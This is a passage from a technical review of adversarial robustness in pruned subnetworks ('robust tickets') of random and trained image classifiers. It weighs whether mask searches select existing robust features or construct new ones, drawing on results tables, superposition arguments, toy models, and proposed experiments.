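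Mask searches such as edge-popup lower the loss directly and have no target network to copy. Pensia and colleagues ran edge-popup on random networks with different layouts but about the same number of weights. They expected these networks to approximate a target about equally well, but the accuracy of the subnetworks it found depended on the layout.

Accuracy also depends on the search method. Tsayag and Lindenbaum report 96% accuracy on handwritten digits from a random network with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units, compared with 85% for a variant of edge-popup in a larger network.

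### Are the tested hosts large enough?

The theorems require a host much larger than its target, but Fu and colleagues found tickets in a random ResNet18 that were nearly as robust as an adversarially trained ResNet18. In the ten-layer example, Pensia and colleagues' host has about 32C times as many weights as the target. If C were 1 and the same ratio applied, the theorem would guarantee that a host with ResNet18's 11.17 million weights contains a copy of a target only when the target has at most about 350,000 weights.

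A better proof could not close this gap completely. Pensia and colleagues' counting argument shows that a host of that size cannot contain copies of every linear map with more than about 2 million weights at η = 0.01. But this limit applies to copying every target, and an experiment needs only one robust subnetwork. The width needed for one could be far smaller, but the theorems do not give it.

The same uncertainty affects practical uses of random networks. In *LotteryCodec*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compress images by storing masks for a random network. They cite a 2022 extension of the theorems to convolutional networks, but say it is still unclear how large a network must be to reliably contain a good subnetwork.

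The theory and the experiments also differ in how the weights are distributed. Pensia and colleagues' theorem also holds for normally distributed weights, and for any other distribution that includes a uniform part around zero. It does not hold for signed constant weights, which gave Fu and colleagues their most robust tickets. If every weight is +σ or −σ, every subset adds up to a whole multiple of σ, so adding candidates never brings the possible sums closer together. Batch normalization can rescale the sums, so a wide layer could still approximate many different weights, but the precision would improve only in proportion to the number of candidates, not exponentially.

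The theorems also require a mask that can remove individual weights. For two-layer networks, Malach and colleagues prove that removing whole hidden units is only about as powerful as leaving the hidden layer random and training the output weights. To approximate even one ReLU unit, such a network would need either its width or its weights to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. This may partly explain why Fu and colleagues found no robust tickets when they removed whole channels, although their networks were convolutional and much deeper.

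## What the subnetworks show about robust features

The theorems on random networks favour neither the selection account nor the construction account, because a wide random network contains copies of fragile networks as well as robust ones. Any evidence for either account must come from the experiments, which differ in the host network, the data used in the search, and whether the weights were trained afterwards.

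### The cases side by side

Where a result has an arrow, the full host's accuracy comes first and the subnetwork's second. Random hosts start at about chance.

| Host, share of weights kept | Experiment | Data used by the search | Weights trained afterwards | Strongest test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ResNet18, 20% | Fu and colleagues | Attacked images | No | AutoAttack, 8/255 | about 42.5% |
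| Random ResNet34, 1% | Liu and colleagues | Attacked images | No | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 45.06% |
| Random ResNet18, 10% | Piras and colleagues | Attacked images | No | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 34.42% |
| Random ResNet18, 10% | *Adversarial Pruning* | Attacked images | No | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 14.31% |
| Standardly trained VGG16, 50% | Sehwag and colleagues | Attacked images | No | PGD-50, 8/255 | 0% → 43.5% |
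| Standardly trained VGG16, 50% | Sehwag and colleagues | Noisy images | No | Certificate, 2/255 | 10.0% → 53.0% |
| Standardly trained ResNet18, various | Fu and colleagues | Attacked images | No | PGD-20, 8/255 | 0% → less than random tickets |
| Standardly trained ResNet-50, 20% | Sazdar and colleagues | Clean images | No | PGD-10, 2/255 | 35.5% → 69.3% |
| Standardly trained ResNet-50, 20% | Sazdar and colleagues | Clean images | No | PGD-10, 8/255 | 5.7% → 12.4% |
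| Adversarially trained ResNet18, 10% | Piras and colleagues | Attacked images | No | AutoAttack, 8/255 | 47.41% |
| Pretrained BERT-base, 80% | Zheng and colleagues | Attacked embeddings | Yes, on clean text | TextFooler, IMDB | 12.2% → 55.6% |

The BERT result provides the least evidence about the two accounts, because fine-tuning changed the remaining weights. Among the other cases, only Sazdar and colleagues' search used neither attacked nor noisy images, and the subnetwork it found did no better than guessing at the 8/255 limit. Every subnetwork in the table with substantial robustness at that limit came from a search that used attacks.

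### The case for selection

The standardly trained VGG16 best supports the selection account. The full network had a robust accuracy of 0%, and deleting half of its weights raised this to 43.5%. The remaining weights kept the values they had learned from clean images. This suggests that the network already contained a robust part and that the deleted weights had interfered with it. The certified result from the same network also supports this account.

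Deleting weights changes what each unit computes, and so changes the inputs to the next layer, but this argument assumes that deletion can only uncover what was already there. A 3×3 filter over 64 channels has 576 weights, and there are about 10¹⁷² ways to keep half of them. A search that uses attacked images can look for new robust features among these possibilities.

Sazdar and colleagues did not use attacks in their search, so its gain at 2/255 is better evidence for selection. However, a network can become more robust to small perturbations without relying more on robust features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes perturbations that exploit non-robust features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of weights.

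The researchers train four more copies of the network from different random seeds to distinguish perturbations that exploit patterns in the data from bugs. The first kind should also change the copies' average prediction, while bugs should barely affect it. In standardly trained CIFAR-10 networks, a sizeable share of the successful weak attacks were bugs, while stronger attacks mostly used non-robust features.

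Bugs are also easy to disrupt. Crawford and colleagues made bugs, perturbations that fooled one network but not its copies, and then randomly cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured the perturbed images. The attacked network then labelled about 86% of the images correctly, compared with 4.5% for ordinary PGD perturbations.

The mask found by Sazdar and colleagues helped most against small perturbations, where bugs matter most. It may therefore have left the network with fewer bugs without favouring robust features. One could check this by training copies of the host from other seeds and counting how many of the host's adversarial examples also fool the copies, then doing the same for the subnetwork.

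### The case for construction

Random hosts provide the best evidence that the mask search constructs robust features rather than uncovering existing ones. Their weights were never trained on images, yet a mask can give them a robust accuracy above 40% under AutoAttack. The mask is easily large enough to store what the search learns. Fu and colleagues also found that tickets from random hosts were more robust than those from standardly trained hosts. If standard training left robust features that a mask only had to uncover, the trained hosts should have had an advantage.

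Each of these points has a reply. The search settings may have favoured random hosts, so the ranking is uncertain. A mask's capacity is only an upper limit on what it stores. A random network does compute features, and some of them may be robust.

If a random first-layer filter has 27 weights of +1 or −1 that add up to 5, a typical sum, it outputs 5b on a grey patch of uniform brightness b, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel value by at most 8/255 can change this output by at most 27 × 8/255 ≈ 0.85, the same as a change in brightness of 0.17. The output therefore still distinguishes a dark patch from a bright one. Brightness and colour are weakly correlated with what a photograph shows, so averaging such outputs over the image probably gives a weak robust feature by the definition of Ilyas and colleagues.

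But a classifier that uses only brightness won't get near 40% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A ticket has to combine many simple signals into features that distinguish cats from dogs, and there is no reason to expect a random host to contain those combinations already. The mask may select existing features in the first layer or two and construct new ones in the rest.

### Why channel masks may fail

Fu and colleagues failed to find robust tickets with channel masks, which suggests that the search works by rewiring individual filters, as the construction account predicts. But they tried channel masks only on randomly initialized networks, and such masks can do badly even when a network clearly computes robust features.

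Sehwag and colleagues removed half the filters from an adversarially trained VGG16. Its robust accuracy fell from about 51% to 38.0% with their learned mask, and to 34.7% when they removed the smallest filters. Removing 90% of the individual weights lowered robust accuracy by only about 2.4 points. They usually retrain the remaining weights after pruning, so a filter mask without retraining would probably reduce accuracy even more.

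One possible reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has units. Each feature is then a direction spread over several units:

h = Σ aᵢfᵢ + b

Here h is the layer's activity, aᵢ is how active feature i is, fᵢ is its direction and b is a constant. If two directions are not perpendicular, activating one feature also shifts the reading of the other. Ordinary inputs activate few features, so these shifts stay small, but an attacker can make them add up. If 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each by 0.2 shifts the target's reading by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.

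*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small models became more vulnerable to adversarial attacks as they packed in more features per dimension, but it leaves open how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, confirmed the effect in models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They also found that adversarial training reduces superposition. In one comparison, features interfered with each other about twice as much in the fragile model as in the robust one.

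Gorton and Lewis's evidence from real networks is less direct. They trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that describe a layer's activity using a few features from a large set, on ResNet18s trained for ImageNet. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately, which suggests less superposition. In the last stage, PGD perturbations raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. But Gorton and Lewis couldn't directly change the amount of superposition in a real network, so they couldn't test whether superposition makes the network fragile.

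If a network holds robust and fragile features in superposition, a mask over units may be unable to separate them. Suppose one layer passes on a robust signal R and a fragile signal F, and the next layer has two units, U = R + F and V = R − F. The host network outputs 3U − V, which equals 2R + 4F. Removing V leaves 3R + 3F, and removing U leaves F − R, so no mask over U and V isolates R. A mask over individual weights can isolate it by deleting the two connections that carry F, which leaves 2R.

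The host already computed R in this case, since R is half the sum of U and V. So selection can work with individual weights and fail with whole channels, which makes the failure of channel masks weaker evidence for construction. But counting any combination of units as a feature also makes the selection account harder to test, because a wide layer then contains a vast number of features, including many that the network never uses. It would be fairer to attribute a feature to training only if it is easier to read from the trained host than from a random host or from the raw pixels.

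### Robust features in the data

Ilyas and colleagues tested directly whether images contain both robust and non-robust features. They began with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and recorded g(x), the activity of its last hidden layer, for each CIFAR-10 training image x. They then took an unrelated training image and changed it by gradient descent to minimize

‖g(x_r) − g(x)‖₂

where x_r is the altered image. It receives the label of x. The unrelated image says nothing about that label on average, so mainly the features that the robust network uses should predict it. They made a non-robust dataset in the same way from a standardly trained network. The table shows the accuracy of new networks on ordinary test images.

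| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Standard training can therefore produce a fairly robust network if the data make the fragile features less useful. However, little of this robustness remains at the usual limit of 8/255. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the network trained on the robust dataset had 2.0% robust accuracy at that limit, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network. This is compatible with the results in the table because 8/255 allows much larger perturbations than the limits used there. Crawford and colleagues attribute the gap between the two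 networks to non-robust features that remain in the robust dataset.

In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a different class, then labelled it with that class. All the labels look wrong to a person. A network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly when the new classes were chosen at random. Accuracy was 43.7% when each class was always changed to the same other class, even though relying on the robust features in those training images would lead to wrong answers on the test images. Non-robust features are therefore enough for a moderately accurate classifier, and standard training learns them even when robust features also predict the training labels. Gorton and Lewis instead interpret the perturbations as containing interfering combinations of useful features.

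These experiments show which features the data contain, not which ones a standardly trained host computes, but the non-robust dataset gives some evidence about the host. Its images tend to look like the unrelated images they started from, although the standard network's last hidden layer responds to them much as it does to the original images they were made to match. Changing a robust feature that much should take a more visible alteration, so most of what this layer computes is probably fragile. Its units could still contain robust signals mixed with fragile ones, as U and V contained R, because an attacker can push such a unit to almost any value through its fragile part. Earlier layers could also contain robust features.

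### How far standard training develops a robust feature

The theorem of Li and Li concerns what standard training does to the weights. In their patch model, each class has a robust feature u of strength α and a weaker but more widespread non-robust feature v of strength β. During training, each filter's weights are approximately Au + Bv plus noise. In the version they analyze, the two coefficients at first grow according to

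A(t+1) ≈ A(t) + c · A(t)² · Σα³

B(t+1) ≈ B(t) + c · B(t)² · Σβ³

where c depends on the learning rate and the loss, and each sum runs over the patches that contain the feature. In their simulation, one patch has α = 2 and fifteen have β = 1, so the sums are 8 and 15. The robust feature is stronger in its own patch, but the non-robust one has the larger total.

Because growth depends on the square of the coefficient, this modest advantage compounds. If A and B start at the same small value, A has only about doubled by the time B becomes large (the ratio is 15/(15 − 8) ≈ 2.1). The network then classifies the training data well and the gradient of the loss is nearly zero, so A stays small. The theorem makes this precise for large networks and also shows that the trained network fails on almost every input under attack.

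In this model, u and v lie along different coordinates, so a mask could delete a filter's weight on v and keep its weight on u. But the same mask would leave nearly the same filter in the random host, with a weight on u about half as large, so standard training would have given the search almost no advantage. This fits the finding that standardly trained hosts are no better than random ones, though it doesn't explain why they would be worse.

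Li and Li's tests on real images measured how well networks classified robust and non-robust versions of the images during training. The results depend only on the network's final answer, so these tests would miss a robust feature that the network computes but that other features outweigh.

### A toy model where the robust features are known

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, uses a toy model in which every feature is robust or non-robust by design. The model reconstructs 100 input features, each usually zero, from 20 hidden units. Elimadi multiplied 30 features by 6.0 to make them robust and the other 70 by 0.2 to make them non-robust. A feature counts as dropped if its weight vector has a length below 0.01.

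When each feature was zero 88% or 90% of the time, the standardly trained model represented all 100 features. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at these two sparsity levels and at two lower ones. This supports the idea behind the selection account, since a model trained without attacks represented the robust features alongside the non-robust ones. A mask could remove the same 70 features by deleting 1,400 of the model's 2,000 weights. Elimadi trained the weights instead of masking them, so it isn't clear how robust the masked model would be.

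The toy model differs greatly from an image classifier. It reconstructs its input and has no labels, so "robust" just means large. The attack can change the input by up to a tenth of its average length, or about 0.9 when features are zero 90% of the time. A non-robust feature is never larger than 0.2, so the attacker can erase or imitate it, while an active robust feature is at least 5.4. Dropping the small features barely affects the model's reconstruction. In CIFAR-10, however, non-robust features predict the labels well, so dropping them lowers clean accuracy.

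The threshold is also very low. Gorton and Lewis note that a learned feature's weight vector usually has a length of about 1, so a feature with a length of 0.02 would count as kept even though the model had barely learned it.

Elimadi reaches a different answer from Li and Li largely because they assume different data. In Elimadi's model, a robust feature contributes 900 times as much to the squared error as a non-robust one, so standard training strongly favors learning it. In Li and Li's model, the non-robust features together influence training more. Whether a standardly trained image classifier contains robust features depends on which model's data is closer to real photographs, and that can't be determined from either toy model.

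### Absent, outweighed or cheap to assemble

A robust accuracy of 0% is compatible with three different claims about a host. Robust features may be absent, and no mask can supply them. They may be present but outweighed by fragile ones. Or they may be absent but easy to assemble, because a search can build them from the host's weights without changing any values.

The VGG16 result contradicts the claim that robust features are out of reach, at least in that network, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two claims. The random hosts show that a search can assemble robust features from untrained weights, so the 43.5% does not require the trained host to contain any. At 8/255, easy assembly is therefore the better-supported explanation, though it is not proven, because a mask might assemble features in a random host but uncover existing ones in a trained host.

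The question is more open for perturbations of 2/255 or less. Training on the robust dataset and searching on clean images both produced networks that resist these small perturbations, although neither the training nor the search used attacked images. Standardly trained networks may well contain some moderately robust features, even if those features are too weak to withstand larger attacks.

### Experiments that could separate the claims

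Several experiments should give different results depending on which claim is true.

| Experiment | If robust features are outweighed | If the search assembles them |
|---|---|---|
| Mask over whole channels in a standardly trained host | More robust than in a random host | Little robustness in either |
| Same search in trained, shuffled and random hosts | Trained host does best | Trained host has no clear lead |
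| Search with a few hundred labelled images | Large gain in the trained host only | Little gain in any host |
| Adversarially trained readout from the unmasked host | Some robustness before any mask | No more than from a random host |

A channel mask is a useful test of whether a network already contains robust features because the mask can store little information. In a VGG16 it holds at most about 4,000 bits, far fewer than the CIFAR-10 training labels contain. If the search found a robust subnetwork, it would be hard to argue that the search had built the robust features from scratch. Failing to find one would be weaker evidence that the features are absent, because they could be in superposition, sharing channels with other features so that the mask can't separate them. Running the same search in an adversarially trained network would show how much robustness a channel mask can recover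 when the features are known to be present.

The shuffled host has the trained host's weights in random order within each layer, and each host needs its own search settings.

The labels on 100 images provide at most 332 bits of information. That might be enough to pick out features that already exist, but probably not to build a classifier for ten classes. The images also carry information, so a random host network should be searched with the same images for comparison. Sehwag and colleagues varied the number of images, but in a host that was already robust.

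A readout is a new output layer trained on attacked images while all the other weights stay fixed. It can find robust features that are spread over many units, which a channel mask would miss. It should be tried on several layers, because a feature that is easy to read early in the network may be lost by the end.

Elimadi's toy model would be an easy place to try these methods first. Its 30 robust features are known in advance, so one could run a mask search on the standardly trained model and check whether it deletes the other 70 features.
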